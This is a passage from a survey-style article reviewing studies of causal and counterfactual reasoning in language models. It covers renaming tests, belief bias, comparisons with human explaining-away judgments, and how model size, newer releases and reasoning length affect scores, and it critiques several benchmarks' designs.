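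A reasoner with perfect causal knowledge would also do worse on such questions. The larger models lost more on e-CARE than the small ones (18.1 points against 11.1), which is also unsurprising, since they know more about the things the nouns refer to. Yu and Zhou found that answers changed more often when a question contained more nouns, but both explanations predict that.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) rename details more carefully, although their questions are not specifically causal. They wrote 12 questions about the introduction of each of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, then made ten versions of every article with invented people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept the versions coherent. For example, events stayed in the same order, and the dead and injured still added up to the total casualties.

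All nine models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers depended on the invented details. When a model got an invented version wrong, it rarely gave the answer from the real article, so it was not simply reciting facts. Scores fell about as much on questions that only required finding a stated detail, and for GPT-OSS-20B both scores fell by 7.0 points. Unfamiliar content therefore seems to interfere with reading a document as well as with reasoning about it. Training a model to reason did not obviously help. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model trained to reason lost 8.1 points on reasoning questions, and its ordinary counterpart lost 7.8.

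### Valid arguments with false conclusions

Placeholders prevent a model from using what it knows about the subject, whereas false premises make that knowledge misleading. For example, "All birds can fly, pigs are birds, so pigs can fly" is a valid argument, and a model that judges only whether the conclusion follows should accept it.

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, gave eleven models six sets of similar questions. They prompted the models to reason step by step and to ignore whether the premises were true. Average accuracy was 72% when the conclusion agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it contradicted it.

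Results vary widely across the six question sets behind the average. For four of them, the researchers used language models to label each conclusion true or false, so some questions may be in the wrong group. The labels are reliable for the other two sets. One consists of syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion), and the other is CounterLogic, the researchers' own set of 1,800 questions covering nine forms of argument. The table gives accuracy on valid arguments, for which the correct answer is always yes.

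| Model | Syllogisms, true conclusion | Syllogisms, false conclusion | CounterLogic, agrees with knowledge | CounterLogic, contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9 | 28.0 | 64.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.5 | 49.3 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2 | 91.7 | 55.3 | 52.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.0 | 62.9 | 91.2 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.8 | 65.9 | 83.2 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 97.4 | 76.1 | 64.8 | 58.6 |
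| R1-distilled Llama-70B (reasoning) | 98.6 | 97.6 | 86.6 | 82.7 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 89.7 | 89.7 | 83.3 | 81.2 |

The gap does not consistently shrink or grow with model size. On syllogisms, the larger Qwen model has a smaller gap than the 7-billion-parameter one, but Llama-3.1-70B has a gap four times as large as Llama-3.1-8B's. Reasoning training makes a clearer difference. DeepSeek made the distilled model by training Llama-3.3-70B on reasoning written by R1, and its gap on syllogisms is 1 point, compared with 30 for Llama-3.3-70B. Every model in the table was told to reason step by step, so that instruction was evidently not enough to close the gap in ordinary models.

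Both reasoning models still have gaps of 9 to 15 points on FOLIO and LogicBench, two of the sets with less reliable labels. Those gaps could be due to how believable the conclusions are, or to one group of questions being harder than the other.

Joishy and colleagues also replaced the words in some syllogisms with random strings, such as "nsjf" for "cat". Accuracy on these syllogisms was between the scores for true and false conclusions. True content therefore raises accuracy and false content lowers it, at least for the models compared. A renaming gap can arise because a model loses the help that true content gave it.

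### Premises that change a causal link

Unlike logic puzzles, which can be solved from the premises alone, many what-if questions require a model to set aside one fact and keep using others. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give the example of a world in which Paris is in Italy. To say which country the Eiffel Tower would be in, a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still remember that the tower is in Paris.

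In the causal test, a model must assume that one event causes another and then say whether a given event causes some other event. Guessing would score 50%. The models tested were GPT-4o with and without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o fine-tuned on 160 examples, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode.

| Stated premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with knowledge | Heavy rain causes flooding | 90% to 100% |
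| Adds something new | Heavy rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | 60% to 75%, about 90% after fine-tuning |
| Contradicts knowledge | Heavy rain causes deserts to expand | Near 50%, slightly higher after fine-tuning |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks, in a question about rain and flooding | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

GPT-5 still did poorly with reasoning when the premise contradicted common knowledge. This is the strongest evidence here against the idea that reasoning models have solved the problem, but the wording of the test weakens it. Yamin and colleagues describe a contradictory premise as replacing a link in the model's knowledge, but in the prompt they only tell the model to assume that the new link exists. In the version without step-by-step reasoning, they also tell it that it may extrapolate beyond the context.

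In their example, the question is whether heavy rain promotes the growth of cacti. If rain makes deserts expand, cacti will have more room. But the prompt doesn't rule out that rain still makes soil wet, which is bad for cacti. An intervention on one equation leaves the others unchanged, so a model that considers both effects could reasonably answer either way. Without a version that states which links no longer hold, it is hard to tell how much of the failure is due to models sticking to prior beliefs.

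Yamin and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts, which avoids any influence from commercial training for factual accuracy. After the models had learned these facts, fine-tuning on questions with altered premises quickly taught them to repeat whatever item the premise mentioned. This gave the right answer to questions like the one about the Eiffel Tower, where the altered country is the answer, but the models never became good at ignoring irrelevant premises. Mixing the altered questions into the original training instead brought accuracy close to 100%, even on the worst type of question. A transformer can therefore learn when to override a stored fact, though these models did not learn to do so from later fine-tuning.

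### Similar questions with opposite answers

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) tests whether a model relies on familiar wording, using pairs of questions that concern the same three events but have opposite answers. In one pair, the first question is whether umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon (no), and the second is whether the monsoon increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams (yes). One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set, so a model that copies the answer from the most similar training question will be wrong.

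The pairs cover confounders (as in the monsoon example), chains and colliders. Half of them use events with a different causal structure that reverses the usual answers, so a model cannot rely on the form of the question. The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, with 1,000 test questions for each structure.

| Training | Confounder (%) | Chain (%) | Collider (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
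| Answers only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Reasoning and answers | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| Reasoning gradually removed from training | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |

Wang, Zhu and Li attribute the poor results of answer-only training to the model matching questions by their wording. But a model that had learned to copy answers from similar questions would have scored far below 50%, and this one scored about the same as before training. The score of a second model, PowerMoE-3B, also changed by only about a point. Answer-only training seems to have taught these models very little.

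The gains from training on reasoning are large, but they may come partly from memory. The reasoning text states, for instance, that no causal path leads from the first event to the second. The test covers the same events, so a model that has memorized the structure has most of what it needs to answer. The questions never state the graph, so a model must rely on that memory or on what it learned earlier about monsoons. Putting all questions about the same events in either the training set or the test set would separate memory from a general method. Wang, Zhu and Li tested no reasoning models and no model larger than about 3 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether either kind would answer the misleading pairs correctly.

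## Comparisons with human causal judgment

Researchers often take a renaming gap as a sign that a model isn't really reasoning, which assumes that people would do better. Several studies have tested this assumption by giving people and models the same causal questions. Most use a small structure in which two independent causes share an effect, because psychologists already know what mistakes people make when reasoning about it.

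### Two causes of one effect

Suppose a bad update or a surge in traffic can crash a server. Each is present on half of all nights, independently of the other. Each has an 80% chance of causing a crash, and something else causes one on 10% of nights. The usual way to combine such causes is the noisy-OR rule, under which the server stays up only if every possible cause fails to crash it:

P(crash) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)ⁿ

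Here b is the background rate (0.1), m is the causal strength (0.8), and n is how many of the two causes are present. The chance of a crash is 0.1 with neither cause, 0.82 with one and 0.964 with both.

The four combinations of causes are equally likely beforehand, so after a crash the probability that the update was bad is (0.82 + 0.964)/(0.1 + 0.82 + 0.82 + 0.964), or 0.66. If the engineers then learn that traffic had surged, that probability falls to 0.964/(0.964 + 0.82), or 0.54. If they learn that traffic was normal, it rises to 0.82/(0.82 + 0.1), or 0.89. This pattern is called explaining away because one cause already accounts for the effect, which leaves less reason to believe in the other. Explaining away also produced the negative correlation between talent and hard work among admitted students.

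Before anyone knows whether the server crashed, news about traffic should leave the probability of a bad update at 0.5. Someone who reasons by association expects surges, bad updates and crashes to go together, so they wrongly think a bad update is more likely when they hear of a surge, whether or not they know the server crashed.

People show this tendency. Rehder and Waldmann (2017) taught 48 undergraduates short causal stories about economics, sociology or the weather. In one, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. The students then answered eleven questions on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how likely one cause was if the effect was present and the other cause was absent. In a master's thesis, *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models*, Dettki (2025) summarises their answers as two differences on a scale from 0 to 1. When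 the students knew the effect had occurred, they rated a cause as about 0.10 more likely if the other was absent than if it was present. In the server example, this difference is 0.35. When they knew nothing about the effect, they rated a cause as about 0.10 more likely if the other was present, although the difference should be zero.

The stories gave no probabilities, so most of the questions have no single right answer. Researchers can only check whether the answers follow the right pattern and are consistent with each other.

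### Four older models

*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini-Pro on the eleven questions. All four models judged the effect more likely when more causes were present. GPT-4o explained away most strongly, followed by Claude and then people. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro instead took one cause as evidence for the other, and they violated the independence of causes more than people did. Claude came closest to treating the causes as independent, while GPT-4o treated them as slightly negatively related.

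The researchers also fitted a causal model to each set of answers, using the priors, strengths and background influence that best reproduced them. The fitted and actual answers correlated at 0.89 for Claude, 0.88 for GPT-4o, 0.78 for people, 0.73 for GPT-3.5 and 0.67 for Gemini-Pro. The fitted strengths of the two causes differed much more for the language models than for people. Rehder and Waldmann had picked topics that students knew little about, but language models are trained on a great deal of text about interest rates and retirement savings, and their answers apparently reflected some of it.

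One explanation of the human errors is that people imagine only a few possible situations. In a psychological model by Davis and Rehder (2020), people first imagine everything present or everything absent, then change one detail at a time. Their answers become correct after enough steps, but if they take only a few, the starting point makes the causes seem to occur together. Dettki and colleagues estimated about four steps for people and two for GPT-3.5, and this account improved the fit for people and for every language model except GPT-4o. This shows that the errors are similar, though a language model could make them for quite different reasons.

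### Newer and smaller models

*Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) extended the comparison to more than 20 models and added a measure of consistency. The measure fits a noisy-OR model to ten of the eleven answers, predicts the one left out, and repeats this for each question. The score is 1 if all the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no more accurate than guessing the average answer every time. People score 0.937.

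The thesis gives the fitted values behind the scores. The figures below are for prompts that ask for a number with no explanation. The last column is the rank correlation with people's answers, which is high if a model and people order the questions similarly from least to most likely.

| Respondent | Background rate | Causal strength | Consistency | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
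| Gemini-2.5-pro | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.946 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.937 | 0.83 |
| People | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.937 | |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.580 | 0.66 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.566 | 0.68 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.277 | 0.34 |

The newer large models are about as consistent as people or more so. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a small model, has the lowest score of all, even though it came out two months after Gemini-2.5-pro. Model size here is inferred from product names. Of 30 models and settings, 27 explained away at least a little, 24 did so more than people, and eight violated independence.

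Reasoning effort matters a great deal for the small models. OpenAI lets users set how much GPT-5 reasons before it answers, and Dettki reports these consistency scores:

| Model | Minimal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.468 | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.980 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.470 | 0.916 | 0.930 | 0.919 |
| GPT-5 | 0.848 | 0.947 | 0.946 | |

With minimal reasoning effort, the full model is far more consistent than the two smaller ones. With low effort, the difference disappears, and GPT-5-nano is more consistent than the full model with minimal effort. Increasing the effort further changes little. On questions this short, a small amount of reasoning can evidently make up for a model's smaller size, though this may not be true of harder questions.

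Asking models to think step by step has a similar effect. It raised the median consistency only from 0.933 to 0.941, but the lowest score rose from 0.277 to 0.692. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite's correlation with human judgments rose from 0.34 to 0.85. Models that already did well gained little, probably in part because reasoning models such as o3 work through a question even when the prompt asks for only a number. Some results got worse, with GPT-4o and o3-mini explaining away slightly less and Claude 3.5 Haiku violating independence more.

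### Placeholder names and irrelevant text

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?*, also varied the content of the questions. They replaced the variable names with random ten-character strings, added irrelevant text, or did both, and ran each version with and without step-by-step reasoning. The irrelevant text was either Latin filler or sentences from another story. For example, a question about ozone and humidity might include a remark that low interest rates make people worry less about retirement.

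Placeholder names made little difference overall. With direct prompts, 79% of models explained away more than people did when the names were meaningful, and 80% did with placeholders. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models' knowledge of a topic affects their answers. The later studies also found no significant difference between any model's answers on the three topics, but that test could miss an effect of topic knowledge because it compares the overall spread of answers for each topic. If a model treats interest rates as having a stronger effect on savings than trade deficits do, some of its answers will go up and others down, and the spread may hardly change.

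Adding irrelevant text to the prompts reduced consistency more. The fitted causal models matched the answers less well, and violations of independence became more common, though still rarer than in people. The share of language models that explained away more than people fell from 73% to 62% with meaningful names and from 80% to 64% with placeholders. Some of this drop may come from the choice of models, because only 20 were given the longer prompts with meaningful names and 14 those with placeholders, compared with about 30 for the original prompts. Step-by-step reasoning restored much of the lost consistency.

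The fits were worst when a prompt had both placeholders and irrelevant text. However, the irrelevant text lengthened the average direct prompt from 134 to 434 tokens when it had placeholders, and only from 268 to 311 when it had meaningful names, so it is unclear whether models resist distraction better when they know the subject. It is also unclear whether models are more easily distracted than people, because nobody has given people either kind of long prompt.

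### How much the high scores require

A respondent could do very well on these questions without calculating any probabilities. It could assume that the effect occurs exactly when at least one cause is present, then answer 100 if something must be true, 0 if it can't be, and 50 otherwise.

If the effect is present and one cause is absent, the other cause must be present, so it answers 100. If the effect and one cause are both present, the other cause could be present or absent, so it answers 50. Its explaining away is therefore 0.5, five times the human level. It also answers 50 whenever the state of the effect is unknown, so it never violates independence. If each cause is present half the time, it gets only one of the eleven questions wrong, the one that gives the effect alone. The correct probability of each cause is then 2/3, because two of the three combinations of causes consistent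 with the effect include it. Its consistency score would still be about 0.98, near the top of the ranking.

Gemini-2.5-pro's fitted values, with a background rate near zero and a strength near one, match this rule almost exactly. Its answers rule out reasoning by association, since an associative reasoner would get the direction of explaining away wrong. But they don't show that the model could revise 0.66 to 0.54 in the server example, which requires weighing one uncertain cause against another. CLadder's explaining-away questions supply numbers, but a model can answer most of them from surface patterns.

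The structure is also familiar. Textbooks teach it with a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off, or grass that may be wet from rain or a sprinkler. Random names hide the topic but leave the form of the problem intact. Dettki acknowledges that developers may have trained some models on abstract versions. Chains, forks and larger graphs would better test whether the skill is general.

The consistency score also misses the biases that the questions were meant to detect. People score 0.937 even though no noisy-OR model with independent causes can reproduce their violation of independence. The values fitted to their answers also imply explaining away of about 0.19, roughly twice what people show. Most of the variation in the answers comes from easier judgments, such as whether the effect is more likely with two causes than with none, and a fitted model can predict those well while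 missing a difference of 0.10.

### Whether departing from people is an error

The models most often differ from people by giving less weight to causes the story doesn't mention. Dettki and colleagues measure this by subtracting the background rate from the average causal strength. Using the fitted values, the difference is 0.98 for Gemini-2.5-pro and 0.39 for people.

If a server crashes on a night with normal traffic, heavy traffic is ruled out as a cause. The probability of a bad update is then 0.998 with Gemini's fitted values and 0.77 with people's, which allow more for other causes. Neither answer is a mistake, since the prompts don't say whether to consider unmentioned causes. Gemini's reading suits a logic puzzle, but the human one would be more useful to an engineer because real servers crash for reasons that nobody listed.

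Violations of independence are harder to defend. The models were told only that "each of the causes can bring about the effect independently", which describes how the causes act and doesn't strictly rule out a correlation between them. A reader might reasonably think that urban societies tend to be less religious. However, Rehder and Waldmann reversed the direction of the variables for some students, so that high urbanization caused *low* mobility, for example, and this had no significant effect on the answers. Real-world knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain the bias. The students also answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have pulled their answers toward the middle and weakened their explaining away, but it could not have created a difference between two answers that should have been equal.

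People and models can also share a bias. Keshmirian and colleagues (2024), cited by Dettki and colleagues, found that people judge a cause to be stronger when it is itself the effect of something else. Language models showed the same bias when set to answer with enough randomness.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions, one of them correct. People chose the correct one 71% of the time, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for GPT-5.2. The model whose accuracy best tracked people's, gemma-4-12b, was right 61% of the time. The most accurate models resembled people less, largely because people made so many mistakes.

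People make mistakes that look much like the ones researchers criticize in language models. Most people know that soup on a stove gets warmer when Ali turns the stove on. When the soup is on the table instead, they often fail to say that it gets colder. Yet if they are told that the soup got colder and asked where it was, they usually choose the table. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason, because people in a second group tended to repeat their own errors when they saw the same questions again, and even justified them.

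Studdiford and Lupyan also disrupted neurons in the language models. Disrupting those that responded to a scenario's particular content reduced the match with human answers more than disrupting those that responded to its abstract structure. They conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching. For people, they infer this from similar behaviour, since nobody can run the same experiment on them. Still, the behaviour alone shows that sensitivity to content doesn't distinguish models from people. A model with a renaming gap may fall short of Pearl's rules and still reason about as well as the people it is compared with.

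## Comparisons across model sizes and generations

Dettki's rankings include models that differ in size, generation, and reasoning length. People call a trend along any of these dimensions "scaling", but a gain along one does not imply a gain along the others.

Comparing models within one family, which a developer has built in several sizes from similar data, comes closest to an experiment on size. Even there, size may not be the only difference, because developers sometimes train the small models on text from a larger one or give different sizes different further training. Comparisons of successive releases, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, isolate size much less well. The data, the training methods and the amount of computation all change at once, public tests have had more time to end up in the training text, and the company usually doesn't disclose either model's size.

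Researchers can also keep the model fixed and intervene on how much it reasons before it answers. If they only compare cases where the model happened to reason for longer or shorter, the evidence is observational, because a confusing question could cause both long reasoning and a wrong answer.

### Size within one family

Two studies from 2024 tested model families that are now several generations old. Their scores are outdated, but their designs show which kinds of ability can change with model size.

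*LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* uses 100 invented events, named event1 to event100, linked by a causal graph that the researchers did not give to the models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 36,000 short scenarios. In the counterfactual version, the scenarios stated whether one event would still have happened without another, assuming it had no other causes. The researchers then checked which causal statement about two events each model assigned the highest probability.

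If event12 would not have happened without event10, a model should answer that event10 causes event12. The 7-billion-parameter model, the smallest, chose this answer 28.7% of the time from three options, slightly below chance, and the larger models did no better than chance. If event12 would have happened anyway, a model should answer that event10 does not cause it. The smallest model scored 53.5% on this question with two options, about the same as guessing, but the larger models beat chance. The larger models may reason better about absent causes, or they may just be more likely to deny causes.

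Models trained only on which event came first also tended to infer that the earlier event caused the later one, and larger models made this error more often. The researchers compare the error rate with a chance level of one in three. That is too low, because a model that rules out the later event as the cause has only two options left and would guess wrong half the time. But when the smallest model was given only two options, it still chose "causes" 71% of the time, so guessing does not explain the error at that size.

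*Nuance Matters* measures causal epistemic consistency, which is whether a model can recognise the order of its own arguments. The model starts with a cause and an effect, such as tutoring and passing an exam, along with one circumstance that strengthens the link and one that weakens it. (The tutor might know the syllabus, or the pupil might sleep through the sessions.) For each, the model writes two weaker and two stronger versions. It then ranks all ten statements, from the one that weakens the link most to the one that strengthens it most, and the researchers compare this ranking with the order in which it was supposed to write them. Ten statements form 45 pairs, so the agreement is

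τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 45

A score of 1 means the orders are identical, and random ranking gives about 0. Llama 2 scored −0.03 with 7 billion parameters, 0.07 with 13 billion and 0.23 with 70 billion. Llama 3 scored 0.27 with 8 billion and 0.59 with 70 billion.

Most of that improvement comes from telling strengthening statements from weakening ones. Of the 45 pairs, 25 contain one of each, so a model that separated the two groups perfectly and ordered the statements within each at random would score 25/45, or 0.56. Based on the reported components, separating the groups accounts for 0.43 of Llama 3 70B's 0.59 and practically all of Llama 2 70B's 0.23. Llama 2 70B orders the statements within each group no better than chance. With a tenfold increase in size, then, Llama 2 became able to tell arguments for a causal link from arguments against it, but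 not to judge how strong they are.

A model can also score well on this measure while being wrong about the world, because the measure only tests whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. A low score may mean that the model wrote five nearly identical statements that no one could put back in order.

*CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2025) tested 21 models from five families on 3,008 school questions. Each question pairs two statements and asks whether the second explains the first. For example, the cerebellum coordinates movement and the medulla controls coughing, but neither fact explains the other. The paper scores the models' answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every answer is correct and about 0 when the answers are unrelated to the truth.

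When both statements were true, Llama's 1-billion-parameter model accepted only 12% of the real explanations and rejected 87% of the false ones. The 70-billion-parameter model accepted 85% of the real explanations and rejected 64% of the false ones. Its coefficient was much higher, at 0.50 compared with −0.01, but it also said yes more often. Among the larger Qwen2.5 models, performance stopped improving with size, but the models continued to say yes more often. Between 14 and 72 billion parameters, acceptance of real explanations rose from 80% to 87%, while rejection of false ones fell from 74% to 66%. Gemma 3 did not follow this pattern, as its smallest model already accepted 90% of real explanations and rejected only 36% of false ones.

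The highest score was 0.55, reached by the best models in three families. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an upper bound on current models' causal reasoning. But disputed answers in the school materials would produce the same limit, and about a quarter of the questions are about mathematics, where one statement can explain another without causing anything. The models also had to reply with only a verdict, so a model that reasons at length might do better.

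The smallest comparison within a model family uses Qwen-VL models, which handle both text and images. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* tested versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on identifying the parts of a causal story, including the mediator, a variable on the path from cause to effect (like homework in the tutoring lottery). The scores here are F1 scores on CRASS, the easiest of the four question sets.

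| Variable | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 44.2 | 47.0 | 52.8 |
| Mediator | 20.3 | 22.1 | 26.7 |
| Outcome | 37.2 | 39.4 | 44.5 |
| Mediator in the counterfactual | 18.2 | 20.3 | 25.8 |
| Outcome in the counterfactual | 16.5 | 18.7 | 23.6 |

The second doubling raised scores more than twice as much as the first for nearly every variable. The researchers infer that larger models are better at carrying an intervention through the causal structure. But all the scores rose by 6 to 9 points, including the score for the cause, which the text usually states outright. A general improvement in reading the questions would have the same effect. On the other three question sets, even the largest model scored no more than about 20 on mediators. A Qwen3-VL model with 235 billion parameters scored 72.8 on the CRASS mediators, but it was also trained in reasoning, so its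 score can't be attributed to size alone.

### Newer releases

A new generation can improve scores as much as a large increase in size. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters slightly outscored Llama 2 with 70 billion on causal epistemic consistency. On the school questions, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters roughly matched Qwen2.5 with 14 billion (0.52 and 0.53). Plotting all these models by size on one chart would mix the effect of size with improvements in data and training.

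In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) test models on three levels of causal question, so their results can show whether newer models improve equally at each. They wrote three multiple-choice questions, one per level, about each of 4,145 short passages. The first asks for a cause given in the passage, the second asks what a new action would lead to, and the third asks what would have happened if something in the past had been different. To limit models' use of recall, they kept only causal links that three strong models did not recognise without the passage. The scores below are percentages for a plain prompt, and guessing would get 20%.

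| Model | Cause in the passage | New action | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 78.0 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-Next, ordinary version | 89.6 | 75.1 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning version | 90.4 | 77.5 | 70.6 |

GPT-5 scored 4 to 5 points higher than GPT-4o on all three question types, so the gap between finding causes and answering counterfactuals stayed at about 21 points. The two Qwen models both have 80 billion parameters but differ in their later training and in whether they reason before answering. The gain between them was 6 points on counterfactuals and less than 1 on finding causes. Gaps between question types are harder to interpret because the questions differ in more than their causal level. Finding a cause that the passage gives is mostly reading, and Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions and wrong options, which people then edited.

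### The GPT-5.2 reversal

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (January 2026), Chang tested models on 454 short scenarios, 100 of which concern counterfactuals. The models could judge a counterfactual claim "valid", "invalid" or "conditional", where "conditional" means that the scenario leaves the matter open. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 75% of the invalid claims, while the newer GPT-5.2 rejected only 20%. Chang attributes the difference to GPT-5.2 answering "conditional" 92% of the time, and calls the result a "Scaling Paradox", although OpenAI has published neither model's size.

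Whether "conditional" is a mistake depends on the scenario. In one of Chang's examples, a small fire starts in a warehouse and a worker puts it out before the smoke reaches the sprinklers. The claim that the sprinklers prevented damage is false, and "conditional" would be a mistake because the scenario gives enough information to answer. In another scenario, Alice presses a button and a light turns on, but there is no description of how the light works. The answer key lists "conditional" for whether the light would have stayed off if she hadn't pressed the button, which is sensible because the light might have had a timer.

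But Chang also presents an almost identical case as a failure. Bob presses a red button and a machine beeps. GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" because the machine might have another trigger. Chang instead counts GPT-4 Turbo's answer, "valid", as correct, on the grounds that people would normally take the button to be the cause. Either convention is defensible, but a test cannot use both. The school example supports the convention in the answer key for Alice. When several causal models fit everything a question states, the accurate answer is to say so. *CausalT5k* (2026), the larger question set from which Chang's scenarios come, likewise treats a refusal as often a sign that the evidence is too weak to support the claim.

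Chang's two main figures, 20% and 92%, also can't describe the same 100 answers, although both have margins of error for 100 answers. If 92 were "conditional", at most 8 could be "invalid". The 20% might come from one of Chang's prompts that allowed only "valid" and "invalid". In that case caution can't explain it, because a model with only those two options accepts any false claim it doesn't reject. Chang's summary of failure types lists the 20% as an example of accepting invalid claims. In a separate breakdown of errors, GPT-5.2 is right 59.5% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 71.5%, and they hedge excessively in only 15% and 12% of cases.

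GPT-5.2 probably did worse on this set, but the drop could be anywhere from 12 to 55 points, and its cause is unclear. Distinguishing error from caution would require knowing how often each model says "conditional" about valid, invalid and truly open claims.

The same paper found that the newer model was better at keeping its correct answers when challenged. Chang asked each model whether reasoning about interventions was sound, then told it that its answer might be wrong and asked it to think again. GPT-4 Turbo abandoned 37.9% of its correct answers, and its accuracy fell from 98.0% to 61.5%. GPT-5.2 abandoned 12.7%, and its accuracy fell from 87.8% to 84.5%. GPT-5.2 would therefore be the better choice only for users who challenge its answers.

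### Longer reasoning

In Dettki's experiments, a little reasoning made GPT-5-nano about as consistent as a much larger model. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks where more reasoning makes models perform worse. In one task, which uses real data, the model predicts a student's grade between 0 and 10 from details such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. Study hours predict the grades well, with a correlation of 0.73, while several other habits hardly predict them.

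Gema and colleagues asked models for more or less reasoning and set token budgets. Without examples, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours when it answered immediately. As its reasoning got longer, its predictions depended more on sleep and stress and became less accurate. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, but Qwen3-32B improved, and o3, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear trend.

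The researchers also let reasoning length vary naturally, took five answers to each question, and ranked the answers by that length. This holds the question's difficulty constant, though a model may still have more trouble on some attempts than on others. Most of the trends disappeared, and only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse with longer reasoning.

The error resembles a causal one because, as they reasoned, the models came to rely on plausible influences that the data did not support. But the task is strictly prediction, which belongs to the level of association. Sleep and stress may well affect grades in general, and a prompt that includes no other students gives no evidence that they barely matter in this dataset. Adding eight or sixteen students with their grades to the prompt largely fixed the problem at every length of reasoning, which suggests that the models lacked evidence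 more than the ability to use it.

Longer reasoning and larger model size also seem to cause different failures. Gema and colleagues tested models on problems from an earlier contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, and found that longer reasoning did little harm. Results about reasoning length are therefore weak evidence about the effects of model size, and vice versa.

### How steady gains can look sudden

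The idea that models need to reach a threshold before they can reason causally gets some of its appeal from tests on which scores stay low and then shoot up. The accumulation of errors along a chain, as in the party puzzle, can produce that shape by itself. Suppose a question takes ten steps, such as reading the graph, choosing the variables to adjust for and averaging over them. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of getting all ten right is

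p¹⁰

With p = 0.9 this is 0.35, and with p = 0.99 it is 0.90. In the table, each row represents a larger model that makes a third as many errors per step as the model in the row above. The last column assumes that a model that makes an error at any step still guesses a yes/no answer correctly half the time.

| Errors per step | All ten steps right | Score on yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 51% |
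| 10% | 35% | 67% |
| 3.3% | 71% | 86% |
| 1.1% | 89% | 95% |

The steps improve gradually, but someone who tested only the first two models might conclude that causal reasoning had just emerged. The rise in CLadder scores between releases could partly reflect the same gradual improvement, if the models work through the questions rather than rely on patterns in them. The same formula predicts how much accuracy will fall on longer problems.

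The forecast assumes that errors are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose a model misreads the graph in one question out of ten, gets every step wrong when it does, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Each step is right 90% of the time, and so is the whole answer, whereas the forecast would be 35%. Reasoning models can also correct their own mistakes, which would make the forecast too pessimistic as well.

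Scores can also fall faster over several steps than they would if errors were independent. In a second experiment, *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* tested how well models could recover a mediator in programming problems from information one, two or three steps back. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 72.2 at one step. If each step carried the same independent risk of error, it should have scored about 52 at two steps and 38 at three, but it scored 63.5 and 9.7. Llama 4 Scout did slightly better at two steps than at one, then fell from 47.2 at two steps to 3.6 at three. These are F1 scores rather than success rates, so the calculation is rough, but no single error rate per step would produce so sharp a drop, and something other than the accumulation of small errors goes wrong at three steps.

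The forecast fails when a model uses a shortcut, because the model skips the steps. Its score would not fall as the chain got longer, but might drop sharply when the wording changed. The forecast can also fail when the task changes, because the error rate for averaging over a table may not apply to deciding which table is relevant.

### Why there is no scaling law to read off

A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts performance from size. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) describes the usual form for a model's error in predicting text, where N is the number of parameters and α is a constant that researchers estimate:

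loss ∝ N^(−α)

If α were 0.1, for example, a tenfold increase in size would cut the loss by about a fifth. Nobody seems to have fitted such a power law to causal consistency, and readers can't derive one from the model family results.

| Source and measure | Family | Parameters (billions) | Scores in order of size |
|---|---|---|---|
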